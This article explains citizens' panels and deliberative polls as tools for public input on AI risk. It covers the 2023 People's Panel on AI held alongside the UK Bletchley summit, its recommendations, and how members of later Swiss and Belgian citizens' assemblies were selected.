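# Citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI risk

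## What a citizens' panel is and why AI became a subject for one

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people who study a public question for several days, question experts, discuss what they hear and write joint recommendations. The organisers pick the members by lottery, usually with quotas for age, sex, education and region, so that the group resembles the wider population. Political scientists call this method sortition, and they call the bodies that use it mini-publics, a term that covers panels, juries, assemblies and deliberative polls. Public authorities have used mini-publics for decades on matters such as town planning, health care and electoral law. Since 2023, organisers in several countries have used them to consider artificial intelligence. An early case was the People's Panel on AI, which met alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

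### How it differs from a poll, a focus group or a consultation

An opinion poll also draws on a sample of the population, and a large one will match the country more closely than a panel of forty people can. But people answer a poll on the spot, and most have had little reason to prepare. The economist Anthony Downs named this problem "rational ignorance" in 1957. One vote among millions changes almost nothing, so a busy person sensibly spends no time on the details. Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate* applies the idea to Californian ballot measures and quotes James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, whose remedy is to give each person "one voice in a small group of 10". Each member's opinion then matters to the other nine, so the briefing papers become worth reading.

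Focus groups are also small, but they serve a client, such as a company or political party. A moderator asks perhaps eight people for their reactions to a product or slogan. The participants do not hear from experts with opposing views or have to reach agreement, and the client usually keeps the findings.

In an open consultation, a government publishes a proposal and anyone may respond. Respondents have time to inform themselves, but they are self-selected and tend to have a stake in the matter or a strong view of it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens on AI and concludes, in its subtitle, that policymakers "are not really listening".

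*Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (OECD, 2020) gives the fullest description of how a mini-public works. It collects 289 cases that ended between 1986 and October 2019. The more rigorous ones choose members by a two-stage lottery. Organisers first post invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population. They then draw members from those who accept, using quotas so that the group matches the census. This reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it, because people who ignore the invitation never enter the second draw. In the learning phase, academics, officials and interest groups with opposing views present their cases and answer members' questions. In many processes, members can request more witnesses if they think something is missing. They then discuss the issue, mostly in small groups, with trained facilitators who stop confident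 members from dominating. Finally, the group agrees or votes on its recommendations and publishes them, and the authority that commissioned the work responds publicly.

The OECD describes the product of a citizens' panel as public judgement, as distinct from public opinion. In its account, public judgement is what a cross-section of people can agree on once they know the evidence and have heard each other's objections. A panel needs both random selection and discussion to support that claim. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* describes a day-long "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public. The discussion was structured and informed, but the participants were not representative of the population. The meeting's recommendations included a standing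 citizens' assembly on AI, with members drawn at random.

Political equality, mass participation and serious deliberation are all democratic goods, but Fishkin describes a trilemma in which a procedure that secures two of them tends to lose the third. A mini-public leaves out nearly everyone, so it loses mass participation, whereas a referendum loses deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* uses a computing term to call the result a "lossy" representation of the public, like a compressed photograph that keeps the main shapes and drops detail. Whether the lost detail matters depends on the question. For example, a group of forty may contain nobody from a small minority that a particular AI system harms.

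### The main forms

The table gives the OECD's averages for the forms that matter most for AI.

| Form | Members | Days of meetings | Product | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1, often over several weeks | Joint recommendations | Ned Crosby, United States, 1971 |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8, over about 11 months | Detailed joint recommendations | British Columbia, Canada, 2004 |
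| Consensus conference | 16 | 4, over two weeks | Joint report, by consensus | Danish Board of Technology, 1987 |
| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2, in a row | Citizens' report | Peter Dienel, Germany, 1970s |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6, in a row | Survey results before and after | James Fishkin, United States, 1988 |

In a deliberative poll, members fill in a survey, learn about and discuss the subject, and then fill in the same survey again. The result is the change in their answers, not a text they write together as in the other formats. Often a control group of comparable people takes the surveys but skips the discussion, to show how much opinion would have changed anyway. The method produces numbers that a minister can compare with an ordinary poll, but it gives members little room to propose something the survey's designers had not thought of. Members of a jury or an assembly can do that,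 though their results are harder to measure.

The names are less reliable than the table suggests. The average for assemblies comes from only six cases, four Canadian and two Irish, which ranged from 36 to 161 members. In Britain, the term "citizens' jury" had a poor reputation by about 2008, and organisers who revived the method ten years later often preferred to call it an assembly. The OECD reclassified five "assemblies" as juries or panels for this reason. The number of members and days is a better basis for comparing processes on AI than the name. The OECD advises at least four full days in person for detailed recommendations.

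### Why AI

Mini-publics took up new technology long before chatbots. The Danish Board of Technology designed the consensus conference for that purpose, and technology, health and the environment are among the most common subjects of national mini-publics. In 1999 fourteen Australians took part in a consensus conference on gene technology in food. They recommended an office to handle the labelling of genetically modified products and a licence fee for the companies selling them. The method had therefore already been used on other technologies when a commentary in Fortune (2023) proposed randomly chosen assemblies to govern AI, some months before the British summit.

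The argument for using citizens' panels on AI begins with risk. An engineer can estimate how often a model will help a user with a dangerous request, but no measurement can settle how often is too often or what benefits would justify the risk. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the extreme case and asks what level of existential risk, if any, a society should accept in pursuit of advanced AI. It also notes that the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, an early attempt by experts to write rules for the field, lacked broad public input. The OECD says mini-publics work well for dilemmas about values, problems with trade-offs, and long-term issues that elected politicians have reason to put off, and questions about acceptable AI risk fit that description.

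Citizens' panels are poorly suited to a good deal of AI governance. A forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, argues that an assembly can say what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and can judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It cannot diagnose a technical failure, which requires specialists and speed and sometimes involves information that is dangerous to spread. It also cannot manage an emergency, though it can decide beforehand what officials may do in one. This division is sensible but a little too neat, because deciding whether a failure is serious involves both a technical finding and a judgement about whose losses matter, and in practice one committee tends to make both.

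The OECD advises against using mini-publics for urgent decisions, national security or yes-or-no questions. Much of AI policy is urgent, and the part that concerns cyberattacks or biological weapons touches national security, so this advice rules out more of AI policy than of town planning. However, the OECD's own collection includes a mini-public that settled a yes-or-no question. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. After three days they recommended going ahead, and the government did.

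Another argument for citizens' panels is that very few people now make the decisions on AI. Stilgoe (2024) makes it in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, contending that a technology on the scale of an industrial revolution is too important to leave to technology companies. Two years later, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, found that people warning about AI also left the public out of the decisions. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore notes that it mentions society only once, as a beneficiary. The public seems to have noticed too. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 60 per cent of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input on government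 decisions about AI, though this does not show that they would give up several weekends to a panel.

Stilgoe also quotes the opposing view from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who told NBC in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Schmidt has a point about predicting what next year's models will be able to do, and a panel that tried to do this unaided would waste its time. His objection is much weaker against a panel that hears forecasts from specialists and then says which outcomes its members would accept, though such a panel depends heavily on which specialists are chosen.

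Ordinary polls are cheaper than citizens' panels, but their results on AI are inconsistent. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey of registered American voters and AI experts, found that only about 26 per cent of voters would trust technology companies to manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group favoured international treaties, intergovernmental bodies or non-governmental organisations. Yet *Lost in Translation* cites polling in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it. The samples and wording may explain the difference, but a minister seeking the public's view could find support for either course. Neither survey shows what respondents would have chosen after spending a day studying the alternatives.

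### How people sort the risks of AI

Discussions of AI risk usually divide it into a few broad classes. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for instance through fraud, a cyberattack or the design of a biological weapon. Accidents are unintended failures, such as a medical chatbot giving false advice. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Wider social harm, such as job losses or people gradually ceasing to make their own decisions, comes from mass use even when every system works as its maker intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the nearest thing to an official list, has three headings: malicious use, malfunctions (which include unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks. The two entries under systemic risks are the labour market and human autonomy. Discrimination, privacy,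 energy use and the concentration of ownership have no separate entries in the chapter on risks.

The report makes no policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in a summary of the same title. A list can still steer policy, because officials can use it to decide which experts to invite and which problems to fund. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, makes this point about public registers of AI projects, where the choice of categories affects what outsiders can see and act on. The Conversation's *Experts alone can't handle AI* gives the example of a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed on rules for the new gene technology with minimal public participation. The agenda covered science and ethics, but not the cost of future treatments or access to them. The article suggests that wider input might have averted the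 high prices of today's gene therapies for sickle-cell disease. This is hard to accept in full because it relies on a long chain of causes over fifty years, but the narrower claim that specialists put their own concerns on the agenda does not depend on it.

The dispute over AI is mostly about how high social harms should rank among its risks. In the 2024 survey, both voters and experts rated these harms about as likely and as damaging as accidents and misuse, which gives little reason to treat them as secondary. The 2023 British summit nonetheless focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that its guests were governments, leading AI companies and research experts. A panel that gets its list of risks from such a meeting can rank them, but its members need time and permission to depart from the brief if they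 want to add others.

### Three tests of independence

Developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models, have also sponsored public forums. A process is fully separate from developers when no developer pays for it, sets its question, or must respond to its result. Many cases are mixed, so it is more useful to state who does each of these things than to label a process independent or captured.

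Funding comes first because the budget determines how many members a panel has, how many days they meet and whether they meet again. Money from an AI developer counts as developer funding even if it reaches the organisers through a university or a charity. The convener, the body that starts the process, usually pays for it, and the OECD recommends that a team at arm's length from the convener run the meetings. Landemore wants national assemblies to have public funding and official standing, which only public authorities can give. But she would start with a worldwide consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, because she thinks nothing else can reach enough people in time.

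The question, or remit, limits what a panel can conclude. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe a democratic process as one that takes a remit and a population and produces a decision. If a company asks people how its chatbot should talk, they have no natural place to reply that the company should not release it. According to Stilgoe, companies that consult the public are much more interested in the design of their systems than in regulation. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to design methods of public participation. They found several shared, mostly unstated assumptions and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the industry.

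Some deliberative processes have a committed audience, an organisation that promises in advance to consider the results and reply to them but does not promise to follow them. Ovadya and colleagues grade such promises on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the authority decides when to start a process, sets its remit and interprets the output as it wishes. At level 2, the output takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3, the output is binding. An authority that stays at level 1 risks little, and critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that lend it legitimacy while the participants change nothing. Mushkani therefore counts a project as participatory only if there are documented points at which people's input can influence a decision.

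If a developer must respond to the panel, members get a hearing inside the company whose conduct they are judging, but the organisers have a reason not to offend it. A process to which nobody must respond passes the test of independence, but it may struggle to recruit and keep a broad membership. The OECD left purely academic exercises out of its collection partly for this reason. It found that when a process has no link to a real decision, fewer people accept the invitation, more drop out, and those who come are more likely to have a strong interest in the subject already.

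## The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 UK summit

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of more than 20 countries met AI companies and researchers behind closed doors. The summit had no place for members of the public, so Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI alongside it. Twelve people joined the panel and 11 finished. They spent four days in London, from 31 October to 3 November, and produced seven recommendations and a verdict on the summit.

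### Who had a say before the summit

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter that called the event "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, and so took a public position on the summit before the panel gave its verdict. Computer Weekly reported in *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* that the signatories complained that the government had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought the agenda focused on remote catastrophes when people were already being fired by algorithm and unfairly profiled for loans. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak had said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be serious enough to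 justify the focus.

The letter's complaint needs some qualification, because the guest list, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (UK Government, 2023), includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, all of which study harms that AI already causes. But they attended as specialists and advocates rather than as randomly selected members of the public.

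*AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (UK Government, 2023) describes how the government also consulted people before the summit. The government worked with the technology trade body techUK, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and the Royal Society. The programme had 24 events, most attended by a minister, and included round tables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Hundreds of individuals, businesses and civil society organisations took part, and others asked questions online. The government called this a "truly inclusive public dialogue". That description is too generous, because most of the participants the summary mentions came from an organisation or a profession.

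In the City AM article *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, a member of the House of Lords wrote that the only parts of the summit open to everyone were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. When the peer asked the minister for AI how the government was involving the public, the minister pointed to two earlier consultations, on the national AI strategy and the white paper about regulation, which had each drawn a little over 400 responses.

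Participants in the government's events broadly agreed with the summit's list of frontier risks and added deepfakes, disinformation, financial crime, job losses, bias and autonomous weapons. Some wanted the government to hear from citizens before it settled its response. Readers cannot tell how many participants held each view, because the UK Government included points made by only one participant and warned against treating any point as a consensus.

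The panel's organisers objected in particular to a passage in which some contributors said that public "scepticism and fears" were holding back the adoption of AI and suggested that the government publicise the benefits. Tim Davies, research director at Connected by Data, replied in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023), which the group issued during the week. He wrote that the official programme had included few if any direct conversations with the public, so it could not have found out what people distrusted. Learning about a technology may also make people trust it less, which a publicity campaign does not allow for.

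### The AI Fringe

The panel spent much of its time at the AI Fringe, a series of talks and debates in London and elsewhere in Britain from 30 October to 3 November. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran the Fringe to include academics, companies and civil society groups that the summit had no room for, and to cover subjects other than frontier AI. Its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. DRCF (2023), a forum of the UK's digital regulators, described a session at the British Library where officials from the competition, communications, financial and data protection authorities shared a stage.

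The Fringe was open to the public in principle. But its organisers ended up inviting mostly businesses and non-profits, according to *AI and the Commons* (2024), an account of a talk by Davies from the European think tank Open Future. The panel was an attempt to make up for the lack of public participation both there and at Bletchley.

In February 2024 the AI Fringe organisers published a report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, with separate chapters from academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel. The civil society chapter called for legislation, questioned whether voluntary codes would make companies put safety first, and criticised the government's new AI Safety Institute for concentrating on frontier models. The industry chapter called for clear regulation suited to each use of AI. It also argued that existential risks lie outside the public's "sphere of influence" and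 that the government should deal first with effects people notice in daily life, partly because this would encourage them to adopt AI.

### How the organisers set up the panel

A writer in Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* got the idea for the panel from a podcast episode about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot measure and reports on it to the rest of the electorate. The writer then circulated a note proposing that citizens review the summit and the Fringe in a similar way. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* calls this a "deliberative review", in which a mini-public watches a debate among experts and decision-makers, questions them, and publishes its own assessment.

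Members of the panel therefore had no single policy question to answer. Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that members were asked to summarise what they had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in future decisions about AI, and make recommendations. This broad remit let them bring up almost anything. But asking people how the public should be involved makes it likely that they will recommend public involvement, and members did so in several of their seven recommendations.

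The main funder was the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, both in Cambridge, also contributed. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research firm, designed and ran the discussions. No AI developer appears among the funders, set the tasks or promised a reply, so the panel does well on the tests of independence. It was indirectly connected to one developer through the Fringe, which had Google DeepMind as a partner. Open Future notes that the panel depended on the Fringe's budget and set-up. Mozilla had signed the open letter against the summit, so there is more reason to suspect bias from the campaigners than from the industry.

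The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation of the panel, a project it had also advised. It sat on the panel's advisory group with Milltown Partners and the Kavli Centre (Connected by Data, 2024).

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs civic lotteries, recruited the panel by writing to people on an opt-in list. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) reports that more than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation drew a stratified random sample of 12 from these, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, town or country, local deprivation, and how much people already knew about AI. Members were aged 22 to 70. Some could explain how AI works and others had never used it. The panel included carers, civil servants, retired engineers and the owner of a tearoom.

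The group was varied, but 12 people can't mirror a population on seven characteristics. All of them lived in England, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were unrepresented. The organisers deliberately set a higher target for ethnic minorities, while retired people were over-represented because they could more easily come to London at short notice. Members were recruited from an opt-in list rather than by the random mailing that the OECD describes, so people who never sign up for such lists had no chance of being invited. The panel was about a third the size of the average citizens' jury in the OECD's collection.

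### The week in London

Members first met on Zoom for two hours on Wednesday 25 October. Many of the good uses of AI they mentioned were in healthcare. They worried about social media, manipulated information, jobs, people becoming reliant on AI, and the possibility of it falling into the wrong hands.

On Tuesday 31 October they travelled to London and began by discussing AI they already lived with, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. They considered whether the default settings for smart speakers' recordings should change and what social media algorithms should be designed to achieve. Davies thought their answers to such questions could also guide the regulation of frontier AI. This seems right for privacy and default settings, but people learn little from using a smart speaker about a model that can help design a weapon.

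The group then went to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg of Meta, the journalist Madhumita Murgia, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith, a member of parliament. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation helped them make sense of what they had heard in an hour of discussion at the end of the day. Members asked whether a machine could have common sense, or read body language as an interviewer does. Several worried that unfair data would lead AI to perpetuate inequality.

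On Wednesday, the most practical day, members tried out ChatGPT and asked it who the British prime minister was. It named Boris Johnson but said its knowledge ended in January 2022. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that many members had not realised that a model learns from data up to a certain date and has no live knowledge. The organisers emphasised this lesson because seeing the tools' limits made members more hopeful about them. Chatbots now search the web, so this limit has not lasted.

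Panel members also visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, where the public could have timed 15-minute conversations with scientists, one to one. According to the Kavli Centre (KCESP), which ran the lab, the subjects included health, work, creativity and truth. After talking to researchers about medicine, one member reasoned that an AI can be no better than an existing doctor where it has no data to learn from. Another concluded that AI's main benefit was saving time.

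At a Fringe session on public participation that day, a panel member asked the speakers, "Shouldn't we start from talking about what is good for society" and leave the technology until later? That evening the group wrote some alternative starting questions: how do we want to work and travel, do we need schools, and how can we deal with climate change? They applied the same approach to film and television, and doubted that faster scriptwriting was worth having if it eliminated jobs and left less room for creativity.

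On Thursday 2 November the group turned to what governments and others should do. After a session on the future of work, they watched recordings of the previous day's closing plenary at the summit, where the working groups had reported their conclusions. They then questioned four experts, named in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023): Katie Arthur from the government's technology department, Martin Tisné of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, and Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK. None of the four worked for an AI developer, and Stilgoe has argued publicly for citizens' assemblies on AI. The last event was a Fringe debate on protecting democratic institutions. One speaker, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, had come from the summit, where she had raised the idea of giving randomly chosen citizens a place on AI advisory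 bodies.

The members drafted their findings on Friday morning and presented them at 1:30 pm at Friends House in Euston. The audience, in the room and online, included people from Google, Mozilla, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, praised the recommendations and told the members that "we haven't heard enough from the people".

The panel took six weeks to prepare and ran for four days, the first of which was a half-day. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitators, had feared that the speed would compromise the deliberation. Afterwards she said that the team had kept to its principles, and she began to promote "lightning deliberation" for other projects. Still, members spent much of the four days in an audience. Connected by Data was pleased that they could give informed views after about six hours of discussion, but this falls well short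 of the OECD's standard of at least four full days.

The members had few doubts about their competence. In one session somebody told them that ordinary citizens cannot understand AI, much the same objection as Eric Schmidt's. Janet Wiegold, one of the 11, answered that citizens can still ask what the technology is worth and whether society wants it. Margaret Colling, another member, says in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* that she had not expected to have a coherent opinion on anything so technical, but by the end she wanted to say a great deal.

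### The seven recommendations

The panel addressed its recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, gives them in full, and in shortened form they are:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global South.
2. A system of governance in the UK with citizens at the heart of decisions. Round tables of scientists, ethicists, civil society, academia and industry would supply the evidence.
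3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training, so that nobody is left behind. Employers could pay into a fund for this.
5. A continuing national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
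7. Transparency from everyone involved, at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The flight recorder is the most original idea on the list. It is modelled on the aircraft device that records data throughout a flight and that investigators open after a crash. That device is also called a "black box", a term people often use for an AI model when they mean that nobody can see how it works. An AI company would keep a similar record of its models, and to protect the company's intellectual property, others would see it only if something went wrong. This is a sensible way to reconcile trade secrets with accountability.

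It leaves open who decides that something has gone wrong and who then sees the record. The panel's own text says that companies could share it "openly". The chapter in the AI Fringe report describes much narrower access, with a tamper-proof trail available to investigators and inquiries when the public interest requires it. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty algorithm could read the record under the panel's wording but might never see it under the chapter's.

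The training fund, which the panel called a "tax pot", would make employers contribute to the cost of retraining people. It had a precedent in Britain's existing levy on large employers to pay for apprenticeships. The panel did not set a rate or say whether firms that replace staff with AI should pay more than others, but this was the only recommendation with a named source of money. One listener at the presentation praised it as "specific and tangible". Tennison and Davies left out the tax when they later summarised the recommendations, though they included the training.

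Members argued for keeping the panel going by comparing themselves to jurors, whom the state already trusts with decisions that change lives. They asked for a standing body that could respond as the technology changed. The group continued on a much smaller scale, with monthly Zoom meetings that Connected by Data had not planned but agreed to support until the end of March 2024, according to its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

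Recommendation 2 would have citizens work on decisions with government, advised by experts, rather than only comment on drafts. The panel did not say who would decide if citizens and ministers disagreed. Recommendation 6 is so general that hardly anyone could oppose it, or tell whether a government had carried it out.

### Red lines and a picture of 2028

The panel also discussed uses of AI that it would not accept. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, summarises these red lines from the report that Hopkins Van Mil compiled from flip charts and transcripts. AI should not:

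- increase inequality or division in society;
- profile people in ways that undermine equality;
- abuse personal data;
- replace human contact where human contact is best for society;
- take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors, or decide court cases.

The rule on courts is the clearest, since anyone can check whether a machine is giving judgment. The rule on inequality would be much harder to apply. Many technologies widen some gap between people, at least for a time, and a regulator would need to know how much widening is unacceptable.

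The chapter on the panel in the AI Fringe report gives the same list without the courts, and adds that social media platforms already frequently risk crossing these lines. Connected by Data edited the chapter, which mixes quotations from members with the organisers' own argument. For instance, it states that AI policy should be judged by whether AI delivers public good, not by whether the government prevented the worst harms. A reader cannot tell whether the 11 members agreed on that sentence or the editors wrote it. The chapter says that members did not agree on every point and that no one group can speak for the whole public, but the published recommendations include no vote counts or minority opinions to show where members disagreed.

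The same chapter reports that members wanted binding law with penalties, looked to the European Union as an example, and asked why Britain was not doing the same. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one of them said. This was the panel's most direct disagreement with the government, as Sunak had just promised not to rush into regulation. It is odd that the demand is missing from the seven recommendations, though this may be because members had a single morning to draft them.

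On the Thursday evening the members wrote a "postcard from the future", describing 2028 if AI had gone well. In the postcard, good education about AI has made the future less frightening. Pupils get individual teaching, cancer research has advanced, and automated prescriptions save health workers time. Transport is cheaper and people can choose a self-driving car. Farmers use AI to plan crop rotation, which raises yields and reduces hunger. Analysis of land use helps provide affordable homes. Software catches harmful content online, backed by laws with serious consequences. People work "smarter, not harder", and nobody has forgotten those who lost their jobs. People spend less time in front of screens, and those with limited mobility have regained some independence.

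Most of this concerns services that people already use and want improved. Several items depend on decisions that no AI system can make. The housing entry, for example, relies on "better inheritance policies", which parliament would have to pass.

### The panel's verdict on the summit and the Fringe

On the last morning, the members reviewed how well the two events had represented the public's concerns. Davies published the result as two lists. The panel was glad to have heard about the creative industries, education, jobs, elections and the need for regulation. It welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement by the governments at the summit, for recognising the importance of safety, and it liked the comparisons with nuclear power and airlines. Members also appreciated hearing about the politics of AI, including that some people do not think AI is a good idea at all.

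The list of what they had missed was more critical. They wanted:

- a meaningful treatment of AI and the climate;
- more about the power that technologists hold, and who ought to have it;
- attention to the harm AI already does, particularly through social media;
- practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction;
- a discussion of how citizens should be involved, and of democracy at every level.

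Members had been concerned about climate since the Wednesday, when they found the Fringe's examples of AI in climate action very limited. Yet neither climate nor weapons of mass destruction appears in the seven recommendations.

The panel's judgement of the Fringe rests on four days of attending selected sessions. It had much less evidence for judging the summit itself, only the declaration and recordings of the closing plenary. Most of the summit took place in private, so delegates may well have discussed practical safeguards without the panel knowing. That would answer the panel's complaint about the summit's content, but its complaint about democracy would remain.

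The request for safeguards against weapons of mass destruction is the most interesting item on either list, because the organisations around the panel had little reason to prompt it. The open letter that Connected by Data helped to coordinate had criticised the summit for spending too much time on extreme risks, and the industry chapter in the Fringe report described such risks as beyond the public's influence. The members had heard a lot about everyday harms during the week and took them seriously, but they also wanted to know what anyone was going to do about the worst case.

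## Who is chosen, what they are asked and which experts they hear

The People's Panel drew its members from an opt-in list. Some later processes began with letters to random addresses instead. Of these, a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI has the most detailed record of how its members were chosen. It brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in selecting people by lot, designed and ran the meetings.

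### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each stage of the lottery. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. Each person got a letter with a short questionnaire about AI, including a question about whether they would give up two weekends for the assembly. 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and free on all four days. The organisers seated 40 people.

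The organisers used a weighted draw to choose 40 of the 177 volunteers. They sorted the volunteers by age group, sex, education and political self-placement on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and set a target for each category using population statistics and the replies they had. They then gave each volunteer a probability of selection that would bring the group as close as possible to all the targets at once. When someone refused or could not come, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

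The effect is clearest for education. About 87 of the 177 volunteers had a degree from a university or a university of applied sciences, and 15 of them got seats, roughly one in six. Of the 90 or so without a degree, 25 got seats, more than one in four. Volunteers without a degree were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen.

| | Answered (734) | Willing and available (177) | Seated (40) |
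|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The political shares leave out people who did not place themselves on the scale, including three of the 40 members.

People with degrees were more willing to give up two weekends, but the weighting brought their share below the level among everyone who answered the letter. That makes sense if people with degrees were also more likely to answer, since the targets came partly from population statistics.

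The weighting was less effective at balancing political views. The right made up 11.2 per cent of those who answered, 6.8 per cent of the volunteers and 8.1 per cent of the members drawn. The left's share rose at both stages. These gaps amount to only a few people, since the right had three members where an exact match would have needed four, and the left had 11 where nine or ten would have matched. The median political position was 5 at every stage, and it would be hard to attribute any of the assembly's proposals to the absence of one conservative.

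Luck had more effect on where members came from. Eight were from the canton of Jura and three from Neuchâtel, which has more than twice as many inhabitants. The EPFL AI Center attributes this to chance and a few refusals.

Nine in ten people did not reply, which was by far the biggest loss and came before any weighting. The EPFL AI Center blames short deadlines and the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI. The Swiss draw had no quota for knowledge of AI, unlike the People's Panel. The 40 members also voted regularly, and most of their households had enough money or some to spare. An assembly like this may include few of the people whom automated decisions about jobs or loans would hurt most.

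Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) records 16,200 invitations and 1,170 sign-ups for 60 seats. The organisers paid each member 320 euros, arranged childcare, offered hotel rooms to those who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels, and let everyone speak their own language. All 60 turned up, and only three dropped out over three weekends.

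The Belgian organisers chose to over-represent young people. They sent a third of their letters to people aged 16 to 24 and aimed to give that group 34 per cent of the 60 seats, far above its share of the population. The group got 23 seats, or 38 per cent. The organisers missed their target of 22 per cent for people who had not gone beyond lower secondary school, who filled 10 seats, or 17 per cent.

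Dropout can also undo the balance that a stratified lottery is meant to create. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), describes a citizens' jury that recruited through online and street campaigns. About 100 people came forward, and a stratified lottery picked 20. The organisers paid members and met at weekends, but only 14 attended the first session, 12 the second and nine the last.

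### What a small group can represent

If one person in ten holds a certain view, a randomly drawn person has a 0.9 chance of not holding it, and the chance that nobody in a random group holds it is 0.9 to the power of the group's size. For a group of 11, like the one that finished the People's Panel, the view would be missing about 31 per cent of the time (0.9^11). For a group of 40, it would be missing about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9^40). A view that only one person in 50 holds is much more likely to be missing.

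| Members drawn at random | Chance of missing a view held by 10% | Chance of missing a view held by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 31% | 80% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 202 | almost none | 1.7% |

Someone who holds an unusual view may keep quiet if nobody else in the room shares it. If 10 per cent of the population holds a view, the chance that at most one member of a group holds it is about 70 per cent in a group of 11 and about 8 per cent in a group of 40. This is a good reason to prefer 40 members to 11, even though both groups are too small for a survey.

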